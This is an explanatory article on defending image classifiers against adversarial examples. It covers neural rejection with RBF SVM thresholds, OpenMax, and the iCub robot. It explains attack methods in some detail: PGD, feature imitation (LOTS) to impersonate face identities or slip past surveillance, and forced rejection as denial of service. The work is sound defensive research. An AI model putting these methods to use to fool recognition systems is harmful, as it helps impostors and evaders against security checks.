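# Rejecting adversarial inputs with a confidence threshold on an SVM trained on deep-network features

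## How a threshold on SVM scores rejects an input

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which consist of layers that each compute new numbers from the previous layer's output. The last layer produces one output per label. These networks make few mistakes on ordinary pictures, but an attacker can fool them with an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly to make a model misclassify it. A person may barely notice the change. A standard network cannot reject such an input because it always returns one of its labels.

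Neural rejection (NR) is a defence that lets a classifier decline to label an input. The designer removes the trained network's output layer and trains a support vector machine (SVM), an older and simpler kind of classifier, on the numbers that the network computes just before that layer. For each input, the SVM gives every class a real-valued decision score. If no score exceeds a fixed threshold, the system returns no label and treats the input as possibly adversarial. Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) proposed the scheme in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* for iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects from a human teacher. They drew on open-set recognition, the study of classifiers that should reject inputs from classes unseen in training.

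A test for unfamiliar inputs can catch some adversarial examples, even though an adversarial picture of a cup does not belong to a new class of object. The test catches blind-spot examples, whose internal representation lies far from all training data, but misses indistinguishable examples, whose representation lies among the training data of the wrong class. Much of the later evidence concerns how often an attacker can produce an indistinguishable example.

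### From an image to a score

Deep features are the vector of activations (unit outputs) that a network computes at a hidden layer, here usually the penultimate one. In the iCub system this vector has 4,096 components. Here x denotes the image and z its deep features. Images of the same kind of object tend to get nearby vectors even when their pixels differ a lot, which is why a simple classifier on z can do well. Keeping the classifier separate from the network is also practical, because a robot with limited hardware can retrain the classifier each time its teacher names a new object, but not the whole deep network.

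A basic SVM separates two groups of points, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Training seeks the boundary with the widest margin between the groups, and a parameter C sets the penalty for leaving a training point on the wrong side of that margin. The boundary depends only on some of the training points, called support vectors. Each support vector gets a weight α between 0 and C, so C also limits how much a single training image can contribute to a score. To handle many classes, the one-versus-all scheme trains a separate SVM for each class k, with the images of class k labelled +1 and all other images labelled −1. With ten classes, every input gets ten scores, one from each SVM.

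In an RBF SVM the scores depend on distance to the stored training points through the radial basis function kernel:

s_k(z) = Σ α_i y_i exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²) + b_k

The sum runs over the support vectors z_i, ‖z − z_i‖ is the straight-line distance, γ controls how quickly a support vector's influence fades with distance, and b_k is the bias, a constant learned in training. Each class has its own SVM, with its own support vectors, weights and signs. Each support vector from class k raises the score of nearby inputs, and each one from another class lowers it. The scores are not probabilities, since they can be negative and need not sum to 1 across classes.

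The system predicts the class with the highest score if that score exceeds the rejection threshold θ, and otherwise rejects the input. Melis and colleagues set θ = 0, so the system rejects an input if no one-versus-all SVM gives it a positive score. They proposed tuning the SVMs' biases instead of θ. Lowering b_k, the bias for class k, makes the system less likely to assign inputs to that class, as raising the class's threshold would. But it also lowers class k's score relative to the other classes, so the two adjustments are not quite interchangeable.

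### What happens far from the training data

As z moves away from every support vector, each exponential in the sum shrinks to zero. The sum has finitely many terms, so it also shrinks to zero, and the score of class k tends to the bias b_k, which does not depend on the input. If any class has a bias above θ, the system therefore accepts every sufficiently distant point.

Mendes Júnior, Boult and colleagues (2016), in *Specialized Support Vector Machines for Open-set Recognition*, proved that with a threshold of θ = 0, an RBF SVM accepts only a bounded region of feature space if and only if its bias b is negative. For a general θ, b − θ replaces b in this condition. When θ equals the bias, the score approaches the threshold from above or below depending on the training data, so the region may or may not be bounded. Setting θ strictly above the largest bias guarantees that it is.

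In an example with one support vector, let α = 2, y = +1, γ = 1, b = −1 and θ = 0, so the score at distance d from the support vector is 2·exp(−d²) − 1. For comparison, the last column of the table gives a linear score, 1 + d, which also equals 1 at d = 0 but grows as the input moves away.

| Distance d | RBF score | Decision at θ = 0 | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | accept | 1.0 |
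| 0.5 | 0.56 | accept | 1.5 |
| 1 | −0.26 | reject | 2.0 |
| 3 | −1.00 | reject | 4.0 |
| 10 | −1.00 | reject | 11.0 |

Among the distances 0, 0.5 and 1, the RBF machine rejects only the last. The cutoff is where exp(−d²) = 1/2, at a distance of about 0.83. More generally, let A be the sum of the weights of a class's own support vectors. If θ > b and A > θ − b, a point can score above θ for that class only if it lies within √(ln(A/(θ − b))/γ) of at least one of those vectors. If A ≤ θ − b, the class accepts nothing. For the example, the formula also gives 0.83. Increasing either γ or θ shrinks the accepted region.

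The example has no negative support vector, but a trained SVM must have at least one, because ordinary training forces the weights of the positive and negative support vectors to balance. Adding one with α = 2 at distance 3 barely changes the scores near the positive point. Along the line between the two, the scores at distances 0, 0.5 and 1 from the positive point become 1.00, 0.55 and −0.30. The score is about −3 at the negative point. Beyond it, the score rises back towards −1, even though the input is getting further from the class in question. These inputs are still rejected, because the score rises no higher than the bias, which is below θ.

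A linear SVM scores an input as w·z + b, where z is the input's feature vector and w is a fixed vector of weights. Moving z in the direction of w raises the score without limit, so it can exceed any finite threshold. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) gives the example of an SVM that separates bicycles from aeroplanes. It classifies everything on one side of its boundary as an aeroplane, and an unknown object far out on that side gets the label with more confidence than a typical aeroplane would. The ordinary output layer of a neural network has a similar problem. It computes linear scores and passes them through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. Scaling up z widens the gaps between the scores, and unless two classes tie for the highest score, the top softmax value tends to 1. A threshold on that value would then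 accept the most remote inputs.

The 1-vs-set machine, an early open-set method described on the project page of the research group at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS), partly repairs the linear SVM by restricting what it accepts. It adds a second plane parallel to the original boundary and accepts only points between the two planes. This excludes points far beyond the class, but the accepted region is still infinite in every direction parallel to the planes, so Mendes Júnior and colleagues list the method among those without a bounded accepted region.

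*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) calls the property that the RBF kernel supplies compact abating probability. In their model, the probability that an input belongs to a class falls as the input moves from known data towards open space, the part of feature space away from the training examples. They built on an earlier notion of open-space risk, which for a given class is roughly the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. If a classifier accepts an infinite region, almost all of that region lies in open space. If the class probability fades with distance, a threshold makes the region finite. Melis and colleagues applied the term to raw SVM scores instead of probabilities. An RBF score does not always fall as an input moves away from the class, as the example with the negative support vector shows. Neural rejection only requires the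 score to stay below θ beyond some distance from the class's own data.

SVMs trained under the standard one-versus-all scheme usually have negative biases without any intervention. Mendes Júnior and colleagues counted the signs of the biases in classifiers trained on 22 data sets. Under one-versus-all, 98.5% were negative on average, ranging from 93.3% on the worst data set to 100% on several. Under one-versus-one, which trains an SVM for each pair of classes, only 50.3% were negative. Their informal explanation is that in a one-versus-all problem the negative examples outnumber the positive ones and come from several classes, so they tend to surround the positive class. One-versus-all is therefore a good scheme for rejection, though perhaps not quite as safe as the 98.5% average suggests, since one class with a positive bias is enough to make the accepted region unbounded at θ = 0. If the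 signs were independent across classes, about one in seven ten-class SVMs would have such a class.

Training for the specialised SVM adds a term λb to the quantity being minimised, which pushes the bias b down, and the procedure discards any candidate model whose bias is not negative. For an SVM that is already trained, raising θ above the largest bias gives the same guarantee, but it also rejects more clean inputs. In LIBSVM, a widely used SVM program, a negative bias appears as a positive constant because the program subtracts that constant from the score.

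The SVM and its threshold operate on the features z, but the attacker changes the input x, and the network determines how far z moves in response. A very small change to the pixels may still move z a long way, across the empty region and into the region of another class. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult, Cruz and colleagues (2019) noted that many open-set algorithms provably bound the risk from unknown classes, but still judged the techniques of the time insufficient for unknown inputs, especially with deep networks. Bounding a region in feature space is useful, but it does not bound the set of images that the network maps into that region.

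### Choosing the threshold

Designers usually set θ without adversarial examples. They record the highest decision score of each image in a validation set, which contains clean images not used in training. To reject 10% of these images, they set θ at the 10th percentile of the recorded scores. With 1,000 images, θ is the hundredth smallest score, and the system rejects any input whose highest score does not exceed it. The share of clean inputs rejected is the false rejection rate. A higher θ catches more attacks but also rejects more clean inputs. Experiments on deep neural rejection (DNR), which extends NR to several layers, have measured this trade-off across a range of thresholds.

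This procedure chooses θ to give a set rejection rate on clean inputs, so it does not ensure that θ exceeds the largest bias. If the 10% point falls at −0.1 and one class has a bias of 0.2, the system rejects a tenth of ordinary images but accepts every input sufficiently far from the training data. Comparing θ with the largest bias is quick and worth doing. A single θ also sets only the average rejection rate across classes. With ten equally common classes, a 10% rate could mean that nine classes lose 5% of their images and one loses 55%.

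If the designer sets the threshold to reject 10% of 1,000 validation images, the true false rejection rate on new images of the same kind will probably be between about 8% and 12%. The validation images also have to be separate from the images used for the final test. SecML's *Deep Neural Rejection*, a tutorial for an open-source Python library, doesn't separate them. The library has a function that computes the threshold for a desired rejection rate on a validation set, but the tutorial passes it the 1,000 handwritten digits of the test set and then picks one of those digits to attack. This is harmless in a demonstration, but in an experiment it would fix the rejection rate on the test images at 10% and leave the rate on new images unmeasured.

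Researchers were fixing rejection rates long before deep learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters degraded by poor printing and noise. He assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected risk. As an alternative, he minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to his 1970 paper, but his 1957 paper already included a weight for rejection.

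The cost-based model assigns a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a correct answer and c, between 0 and 1, to a rejection. If the most probable class has probability p, answering with that class has an average penalty of 1 − p and rejecting has a penalty of c, so the best policy is to reject whenever p < 1 − c. With c = 0.1, the classifier answers only when p is at least 0.9.

Chow's rule deals with ambiguity, such as a smudged letter that could be a c or an e. It assumes that the input belongs to one of the known classes and that the probabilities are correct. Mahdavi and Carvalho stress that this differs from the open-set problem, in which the input may belong to no known class and a classifier can be confidently wrong about it. The threshold in neural rejection can reject both kinds of input, because an image halfway between two classes may have a low score for each of them, and so may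 an image far from every class. A low score alone does not show which kind of input the system received, and either kind can occur without an attacker. Mahdavi and Carvalho also point out that the right threshold depends on the operating environment, so an image that differs only slightly from the training images may score below a threshold chosen in the laboratory.

At a 10% false rejection rate, the share of rejected inputs that are attacks depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is an attack and that the system rejects 80% of attacks. Out of a million inputs, it rejects 800 of the 1,000 attacks and 99,900 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so under 1% of its rejections are attacks. If a tenth of all inputs were attacks, nearly half of its rejections would be attacks.

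When attacks are rare, a rejection makes an attack about eight times as probable, raising the probability from 0.1% to 0.8%, but that is still too low for a rejection to serve as an alarm. For half of the rejections to be attacks at the same detection rate, the false rejection rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.08%. Whether 10% is tolerable depends on what follows a rejection. In the iCub design, the robot can ask its human teacher to label the object, which takes the teacher a moment and may give the robot a new example to learn from. Rudd, Scheirer and colleagues (2015) describe a similar use for open-set systems, in which a human operator assigns new labels to inputs from unseen classes. A system that must act within a fraction of a second, or that handles millions of inputs with nobody watching, has no such easy fallback.

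### Testing the system against an attacker

Anyone testing the defence has to state what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured in some norm. The ℓ2 norm, for instance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. A budget means little without its norm and the scale of the pixel values, because a change of size 1 is large when pixels run from 0 to 1 but tiny when they run from 0 to 255.

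In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute how any change in the input affects the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that access and relies on the model's outputs or on a substitute model trained to imitate it. In a defence-aware attack, the attacker optimises against the whole system, including the rejection rule. A white-box attack is not necessarily defence-aware, because an attacker who knows every weight of the neural network may still target the network alone and ignore the SVM on top of it. Such an attack often leaves the features in the empty region between classes, where the threshold rejects the input, so the defence looks stronger than it is.

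Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard tool for white-box attacks. The attacker chooses a number to minimise, the loss, and improves the input in small steps. Melis and colleagues used the gap between the score of the true class y and the best score among the other classes:

Ω(x′) = s_y(x′) − max s_j(x′), with j ranging over all classes except y

The attacker starts from the original image, computes the gradient of Ω, and takes a small step in the opposite direction, along which Ω falls fastest. If the new image lies outside the budget, the attacker projects it back, which for the ℓ2 norm means shrinking the total change until its length is ε. The attacker also resets any pixel value outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value. These steps repeat until Ω stops changing. This is the error-generic form, in which any wrong label will do. In the error-specific form, the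 attacker picks a target class and increases that class's lead over the others. The attacker can also confine the change to one part of the image, such as a sticker on a bottle, by fixing all other pixels at their original values.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the SVM score with respect to the input x is the gradient of the score with respect to the features z, multiplied by the derivative of z with respect to x. Standard deep-learning software computes the second factor automatically. For the RBF score, the first factor is −2γ Σ α_i y_i (z − z_i) exp(−γ‖z − z_i‖²).

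The exponential that flattens distant scores also makes their gradient vanish. In the one-point example, the slope is −1.47 at distance 1 and about −0.0015 at distance 3, a thousand times smaller. An attack that enters the empty region therefore has almost no gradient to follow out of it. PGD may fail there because no adversarial example exists within the budget or only because the search stalled, and the final accuracy is the same in both cases.

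The loss also needs to fit the rejection rule. The attacker wins only if the score of some wrong class exceeds both the true class's score and θ. Suppose that θ = 0 and an attack lowers the true class's score to −0.9 while the best wrong class reaches −0.2. Ω is then −0.7, which would be a clear success against a classifier that cannot reject, but this system rejects the input. Replacing s_y with the larger of s_y and θ gives a loss that is negative exactly when the attacker wins. The plain gap Ω can still serve as a defence-aware loss if the attacker keeps pushing after the label flips, because raising the wrong class's score eventually carries it over the threshold, but one should count successes with the full decision rule rather than the sign of Ω.

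Repeating the attack at different budgets ε gives a security evaluation curve, which plots accuracy against ε. Melis and colleagues preferred this to the then common practice of searching for the smallest change that flips the label, because an example that barely crosses a boundary shows little about what a more determined attacker could do. The curve also helps check whether the attack is working. With a large enough budget, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else that the system accepts, so accuracy must eventually reach zero. If the curve levels off well above zero at very large ε, the most likely explanation is that the optimisation failed.

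On these curves, rejecting a clean input (ε = 0) counts as an error, because the system should have labeled it, while rejecting an attacked input counts as a success. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of inputs attacked within the stated budget that the system either rejects or classifies correctly. An undefended network cannot reject inputs, so only its correct classifications count.

Switching between the two conventions can by itself make a curve rise at its left edge. If a system labels 890 of 1,000 test images correctly, labels 10 wrongly and rejects 100, its accuracy at ε = 0 is 89%, because the rejections count as errors. If an attacker then makes changes too small to alter any decision, the rejections count as successes and the accuracy becomes 99%.

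Counting every rejection of an attacked input as a success is reasonable when the attacker wants a wrong label, but it overstates robustness when the attacker would be satisfied with stopping the system from working, for example by making a robot halt at each rejection. It also gives a system that rejects every input a robust accuracy of 100% at any attack budget, even though that system classifies nothing. Robust accuracies are therefore comparable only at the same false rejection rate.

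## OpenMax: open-set rejection and the attacks on it

OpenMax replaces a deep network's softmax layer and can return "unknown" as well as one of the trained classes. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced it two years before neural rejection. Both schemes reject an input whose internal representation lies far from the training data. Researchers later attacked OpenMax by exploiting its distance test, and the same kind of attack can be used against neural rejection.

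### How OpenMax scores an input

OpenMax works on the activation vector, which holds the raw score a network computes for each class just before softmax. Neural rejection uses the hidden layer one step earlier.

Bendale and Boult used the whole vector because related classes tend to respond together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the scores for other sharks, whales and large fish, but not for baseballs. They were especially concerned with fooling images, which a network labels with high confidence although people cannot recognise anything in them. Such an image often raises one class's score without producing the usual pattern in the other scores.

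To prepare OpenMax, the designer takes the training images that the network classifies correctly and averages their activation vectors within each class to get that class's mean activation vector. For each class, the designer then measures how far each image lies from the mean and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances. Bendale and Boult used the 20 largest. The fitted curve W(d) rises from 0 to 1 with the distance d and estimates the probability that an input at that distance is an outlier for the class. Because each class has its own curve, an input can lie farther from the mean of a class with varied images before it is considered a likely outlier.

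For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by score and revises the top α of them, with α = 10 in the main experiments. It multiplies the score v_i of the class at rank i by a weight:

ω_i = 1 − ((α − i)/α) · W_i(d_i)

Here d_i is the distance from the input's activation vector to that class's mean. The formula printed in the paper has a decaying exponential in place of W, which would penalise nearby inputs instead of distant ones, but the accompanying text describes the rising curve. The unknown class's score is the total amount removed from the known classes' scores, Σ v_i(1 − ω_i). Softmax then turns all the scores, including the unknown class's, into probabilities. OpenMax rejects the input if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

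Suppose a network with three classes gives an image scores of 10, 6 and 2. Ordinary softmax assigns the leading class a probability of 98%. With α = 3, suppose the image is far from the leading class's mean (W = 0.9) and moderately far from the second class's mean (W = 0.6). The weights are then 0.4, 0.8 and 1, which reduce the scores to 4, 4.8 and 2. The unknown class receives the amounts removed, 6 + 1.2 = 7.2, which gives it a probability of 88%, so OpenMax rejects the image. If the image were close to the leading class's mean, with W = 0.05, that class would keep a score of 9.67 and OpenMax would accept it with a probability of 99%.

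With α = 10 and W close to 1, OpenMax leaves the leading class about a tenth of its score and moves the rest to the unknown class. Raising the leading score therefore raises the unknown class's score more than the leading class's revised score, whereas in ordinary softmax it would only increase confidence. This assumes positive scores, since negative ones would lower the unknown class's score. Bendale and Boult offered a proof that OpenMax has the compact abating property and so limits open-space risk in the space of activation vectors, not images.

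The result also depends on the distance measure. Bendale and Boult combined Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. They warned that cosine distance alone may not limit the accepted region, since a point can lie in the right direction but very far away. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) tests a version of OpenMax that applies cosine distance alone to hidden-layer features, so it lacks the protection that Euclidean distance adds.

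### What it shares with an RBF SVM

Both OpenMax and an RBF SVM compare an input with stored points and accept it only if it is close enough to some of them. The SVM's many support vectors can give its accepted region an irregular shape, whereas OpenMax measures distance from a single stored centre per class. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that one centre might be too crude for objects that look different from different sides, and suggested several per class as an extension.

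OpenMax adjusts the scores of the network's own classifier, while neural rejection replaces that classifier with an SVM. OpenMax therefore avoids a second round of training, but it has more settings to choose: the number of distances in the Weibull fit, the number of classes to revise and the probability threshold. Bendale and Boult proposed tuning these settings on training images plus a sample of images from unknown classes. A designer can set the threshold for neural rejection using only clean images of the known classes.

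### Tests without an attacker

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet 2012 competition. Their test set had 80,000 images: 50,000 validation images from the known classes, 15,000 images from classes the organisers had dropped since 2010, and 15,000 fooling images.

They scored the methods by the F-measure, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correctly classified validation images, FP counts wrongly classified ones, and FN counts unknown and fooling images that the system accepted as known. OpenMax scored 0.595. A 1-vs-set machine, a linear open-set SVM that accepts points between two parallel planes, scored 0.407 on the same activation vectors. AlexNet labels only 57.1% of validation images correctly, which limits the score a rejector can reach. A network with that accuracy and no rejection would score about 0.53. Rejecting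 every unknown and fooling image, with no other change, would raise that to about 0.73, so OpenMax covered roughly a third of the gap.

OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly (4.3% of the test set) than softmax with its best threshold, and 9,847 more than the plain network. It was better at rejecting fooling images than real images from unknown classes, some of which closely resemble known ones. For example, it labelled a subway train as a streetcar with a probability of 64%, compared with 52% for softmax.

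Bendale and Boult called the loss of correct classifications modest, but they showed it in graphs and examples and did not compare the methods at a fixed false rejection rate. Fitting the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances caught more unknown and fooling images but also rejected more known images, and the F-measure fell. In one example, OpenMax rejected a picture of a gyromitra, a kind of mushroom, that softmax labelled correctly with a probability of 99.9%.

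Later tests without attacks also found limits. Bisgin and colleagues compared open-set methods on three divisions of ImageNet into known and unknown classes. OpenMax did better with networks that had also been trained on examples of other classes, but most of the methods did poorly on classes that were absent from training. Bisgin and colleagues pointed out that a method applied after training cannot improve the features. If known and unknown classes overlap in the features, adjusting the scores will not separate them.

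Bendale and Boult left adversarial examples out of their experiments, but they showed one that OpenMax rejected, an image of a hammerhead shark altered so that the network labelled it a scuba diver. They argued that the result of a larger test would depend mostly on which examples were chosen. If the target classes were chosen at random, most would be very different from the original, so OpenMax would probably reject the images. It would probably accept a hammerhead altered to be labelled a great white shark, because the activation vectors would be similar.

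This reasoning applies to attacks that target only the network. Bendale and Boult argued that an attacker who knows about OpenMax would face a difficult task, because an adversarial image would have to raise the wrong class's score while keeping the other 999 scores in their usual relation to it. They expected this to shrink the space of successful attacks considerably, but did not build an attack to test it.

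### Imitating the features of another class

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2017), in *Adversarial Robustness*, built one. Their method, LOTS, does not need to treat the 999 other scores as separate constraints. The attacker chooses a target activation vector t and changes the image x until its own activation vector f(x) resembles t, by reducing the squared distance between them:

L(x) = ½‖t − f(x)‖²

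The attacker follows the gradient of L in small steps, as in PGD, and scales each step so that no pixel value changes by more than 1 on a scale from 0 to 255. The attack succeeds as soon as the classifier returns the desired class, and fails if that doesn't happen within 500 steps. Rozsa and colleagues measured how similar the original and altered images would look to a person, on a scale where 1 means identical, instead of setting a fixed perturbation budget.

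This loss also suits an attack on an RBF SVM, whose own score has almost no gradient far from the training data. The gradient of L with respect to the features is f(x) − t, which grows with distance from the target, so it is still large there. The attacker can use the features of any accepted image as t.

Rozsa and colleagues compared softmax and OpenMax on GoogLeNet. They started from eight correctly classified photographs and four unrecognisable images, two with regular patterns and two of random noise. They tried to get each image classified as every other class, making 999 or 1,000 attempts per image. One version of the attack aimed at an artificial vector, with 100 for the desired class and −100 for all others. Another aimed at the desired class's mean activation vector, from which OpenMax measures distance. The table gives success rates averaged over the images in each group.

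| Starting images | Target vector | Success against softmax | Success against OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 photographs | artificial | 99.9% | 81.2% |
| 8 photographs | class mean | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| 4 unrecognisable images | artificial | 99.6% | 77.3% |
| 4 unrecognisable images | class mean | 96.0% | 95.9% |

OpenMax gave some protection against attacks aimed at the artificial target, which no real image resembles. Moving towards that target raises the desired class's score but can leave the features far from the class mean, producing a blind-spot example that OpenMax can reject. Aiming at the class mean removes this protection because it produces an indistinguishable example. The changes were also hard to see, with average similarity scores between 0.991 and 0.997 for the photographs. Rozsa and colleagues found no significant difference in similarity scores between softmax and OpenMax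 for the class-mean attack when they counted each failed attack as 0 (p = 0.741).

Rozsa and colleagues used only twelve starting images and left out part of OpenMax's rejection rule. They took the most probable class without requiring a minimum probability. One attack altered an image of a stingray, which OpenMax had recognised with 92.2% confidence, so that OpenMax classified it as a goldfish with 28.9% confidence. A 30% threshold would have rejected the altered image. But the attack stopped as soon as it succeeded, and more steps towards the goldfish mean would probably have raised the confidence.

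The attacker needs the network's weights to compute the gradient, but may not need OpenMax's stored means. Rozsa and colleagues conjectured that averaging the activation vectors of several correctly classified images of the desired class would work about as well as using the stored mean. If so, keeping the rejector's parameters secret would give little protection against an attacker who has the network.

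The same group had already used feature imitation against face recognition in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2016). Many face recognition systems use a network to compute a feature vector for a face, then accept a claimed identity if that vector is close enough to a stored template. The group set the distance thresholds so that, without an attack, only one in 1,000 comparisons between different people passed. They then altered pictures of twelve people to match each of about 2,620 identities. The attack reached every identity in the systems with distance thresholds, but only about 98% in the network's ordinary classifier, and the changes needed to fool the distance-based systems were generally less visible. Cosine distance recognised faces more accurately than Euclidean distance but was also easier to attack. A threshold that stops almost all accidental matches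 can therefore give no protection against deliberate ones. LOTS is still used for face recognition, as in *FAME* (2026).

Attacks that ignore the distance test can also do a lot of damage. In *Open-set Adversarial Defense*, Shao, Perera and colleagues (2020) trained a network on six of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 image dataset and added an OpenMax layer. They measured its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random known image and a random unknown one in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing. An attack with a single gradient step on the network's ordinary classification loss cut the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.52. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.3, which is a large change if pixels run from 0 to 1. Shao and colleagues then trained a different network on attacked images, with extra layers to remove noise from the features. It reached 0.79 against the same attack and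 0.71 against PGD with five steps.

### False familiarity and false novelty

An attacker can try to cause either of an open-set system's two errors. A false-familiarity attack makes an input from an unseen class look known, so the system accepts it, and a false-novelty attack makes an input from a known class look unseen, so the system rejects it. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) compares the two attacks on a system simpler than OpenMax. That system uses the network's highest raw class score as a measure of familiarity. Neural rejection has a similar rule, but its scores come from an SVM.

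They started from the familiarity hypothesis of Dietterich and Guyer, who proposed that such systems detect the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. If so, an attacker could hide a new object by adding a trace of something familiar. Dietterich and Guyer predicted that this would be very easy and that causing false alarms might also be possible. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) still describes existing open-set methods as relying on missing familiar features, and proposes also using evidence of unfamiliar ones.

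False novelty seems harder to cause than false familiarity, because the attacker has to lower every class score that might exceed the threshold instead of raising just one. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, with 20 known classes and 180 unseen ones. Without an attack, the AUROC was 0.83. They distinguished informed attackers, who know whether an image belongs to a known class, from uninformed attackers, who apply the same kind of attack to every image.

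For informed attackers, false familiarity was more effective than false novelty. With a single gradient step, it reduced the AUROC to 0.12, compared with 0.34 for false novelty. With repeated steps and a budget of 0.07 per pixel value for both attacks, the AUROC fell to 0.01 and 0.06, respectively. An AUROC near 0 means the ranking is almost perfectly reversed.

For uninformed attackers, false novelty worked better than false familiarity. A false-familiarity attack on every image raised the scores of known and unseen classes alike, which largely preserved their order. A false-novelty attack lowered the scores of known classes more than those of unseen classes, which destroyed that order.

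The uninformed result may mislead a designer, because the AUROC measures only the order of the scores, while a deployed system uses a fixed threshold. The uninformed false-familiarity attack could push the median score above the 99th percentile of the original scores. A threshold set on clean images would accept at least half of all attacked images, even though the AUROC had barely changed. The informed setting is also often the realistic one, since attackers usually know what their image shows.

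The AUROC of 0.01 in the informed results means that a known image outscores an attacked image from an unseen class in only 1% of pairs. Any fixed threshold that accepts 90% of known images can therefore reject at most about 1% of the attacked ones. Enevoldsen and colleagues tested only one network design and one data set, and the attacker had the full model, so these figures may not carry over to other systems.

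In *Adversarial Threats to Automatic Modulation Open Set Recognition in Wireless Networks*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that OpenMax is also vulnerable to false familiarity. They trained systems to recognise eight ways of encoding information in a radio signal and tested them on three others. Even without an attack, OpenMax flagged only 23.3% of the unknown signals as unknown. A PGD attack that increased the network's confidence in its predicted class cut this to 1.3%.

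### Forced rejection as denial of service

A false-novelty attack forces a system to reject inputs rather than mislabel them. This can stop the system from working, for example by overloading the human reviewers who handle rejected inputs. The rejection option therefore makes a denial-of-service attack possible. Robust accuracy does not reveal this attack, because each forced rejection is counted as a success for the defence.

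The figures from Enevoldsen and colleagues suggest that a system with a threshold strict enough to be useful against unfamiliar objects could reject most attacked images of known objects. At an AUROC of 0.06, an attacked image from a known class outscores an untouched image from an unseen class in only 6% of pairs. Any threshold that rejects half of the unseen-class images must therefore also reject at least about 88% of the attacked known-class images.

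Forced rejection may be even easier against OpenMax or neural rejection. These systems accept only limited regions around the training data, so the attacker can succeed by moving the features out of those regions in almost any direction. A higher rejection threshold makes it harder to pass off an unknown object as a known one, but it also reduces the change needed to force a rejection. A designer who expects both attacks has to measure separately what share of attacked known inputs the system rejects and what share it mislabels.

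## The iCub robot: the first test of neural rejection

Melis and colleagues tested neural rejection on a robot because robots work close to people, so a wrong label could do more harm there than in a purely digital system. Other researchers had already fooled object and face recognition with adversarial examples, but Melis and colleagues claimed to be the first to fool a robot-vision system based on deep learning.

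### How iCub recognises objects

The vision system came from *Teaching iCub to recognize objects using deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, 2015). A human teacher stands in front of the robot, names an object aloud and rotates it for 20 seconds. The robot tracks the moving object, crops it out of each camera frame and feeds the crop to a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs. It then passes the 4,096 activations of the network's penultimate layer, called fc7, to a separate classifier, whose classes are the objects the teacher has shown rather than the network's own labels.

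Pasquale and colleagues reused an existing network because training one from scratch takes very many images and a lot of computation, which they considered impractical in robotics. Their own classifier was linear, and the robot could update it with little computation as new examples arrived.

Neural rejection suits this arrangement because it replaces only the part that the robot already retrains. Demontis (2018), a co-author of the study, argues more generally in the doctoral thesis *Securing Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks* that in many applications the designer cannot change the features, so the only way to improve security is to make the classifier less vulnerable.

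An RBF SVM needs more memory than the linear classifier it replaces. A linear classifier for 28 objects stores 28 weight vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 115,000 numbers. An RBF SVM has to store its support vectors. If all 2,800 training images became support vectors, it would store about 11.5 million numbers, a hundred times as many. Melis and colleagues called their defence computationally efficient. It is efficient compared with retraining the network, but they gave no timings and did not test an RBF SVM that learns online.

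The system made many mistakes even without an attacker. Pasquale and colleagues collected a dataset, iCubWorld28, with seven categories of household object, such as cups and sponges, and four objects in each. They recorded every object on four days. With 100 training images per object, the classifier labelled 66% to 68% of test images correctly when the training and test images came from the same day. A classifier trained on the first day's images labelled only 37% of the third day's images correctly.

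This drop between days matters for a defence that rejects unfamiliar inputs. If ordinary changes between recording sessions also change the features, a threshold chosen on one day's images could reject many more clean images on another day. Melis and colleagues did not report the rate of false rejections across days.

Pasquale and colleagues raised the accuracy by taking the most frequent label over up to 50 frames, about four seconds of video. Melis and colleagues attacked single images, without this vote. An attacker facing the full system would have to fool the classifier in enough frames to win the vote while the object turns in front of the camera.

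### The attack on the whole system

Both forms of the attack use Ω, the score s_k of one class k minus the best score among the other classes. In the error-generic form, k is the true class and the attacker minimises Ω. A wanted person trying to get past a surveillance camera can use this form, because any wrong identity will do. In the error-specific form, k is the target class and the attacker maximises Ω. An impostor uses this form because they need to be recognised as a particular person.

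Suppose an image of a detergent bottle scores 0.8 for detergent, −0.1 for sponge and −0.3 for cup. For the error-generic attack, Ω is 0.8 − (−0.1) = 0.9, and the attacker starts by lowering the detergent score and raising the sponge score, because sponge is the closest competitor. For an error-specific attack aimed at cup, Ω is −0.3 − 0.8 = −1.1. The attacker has to raise the cup score above every other score, which will usually take a larger change to the image. Either attack gets past the rejection rule at θ = 0 only if the winning wrong score is also positive.

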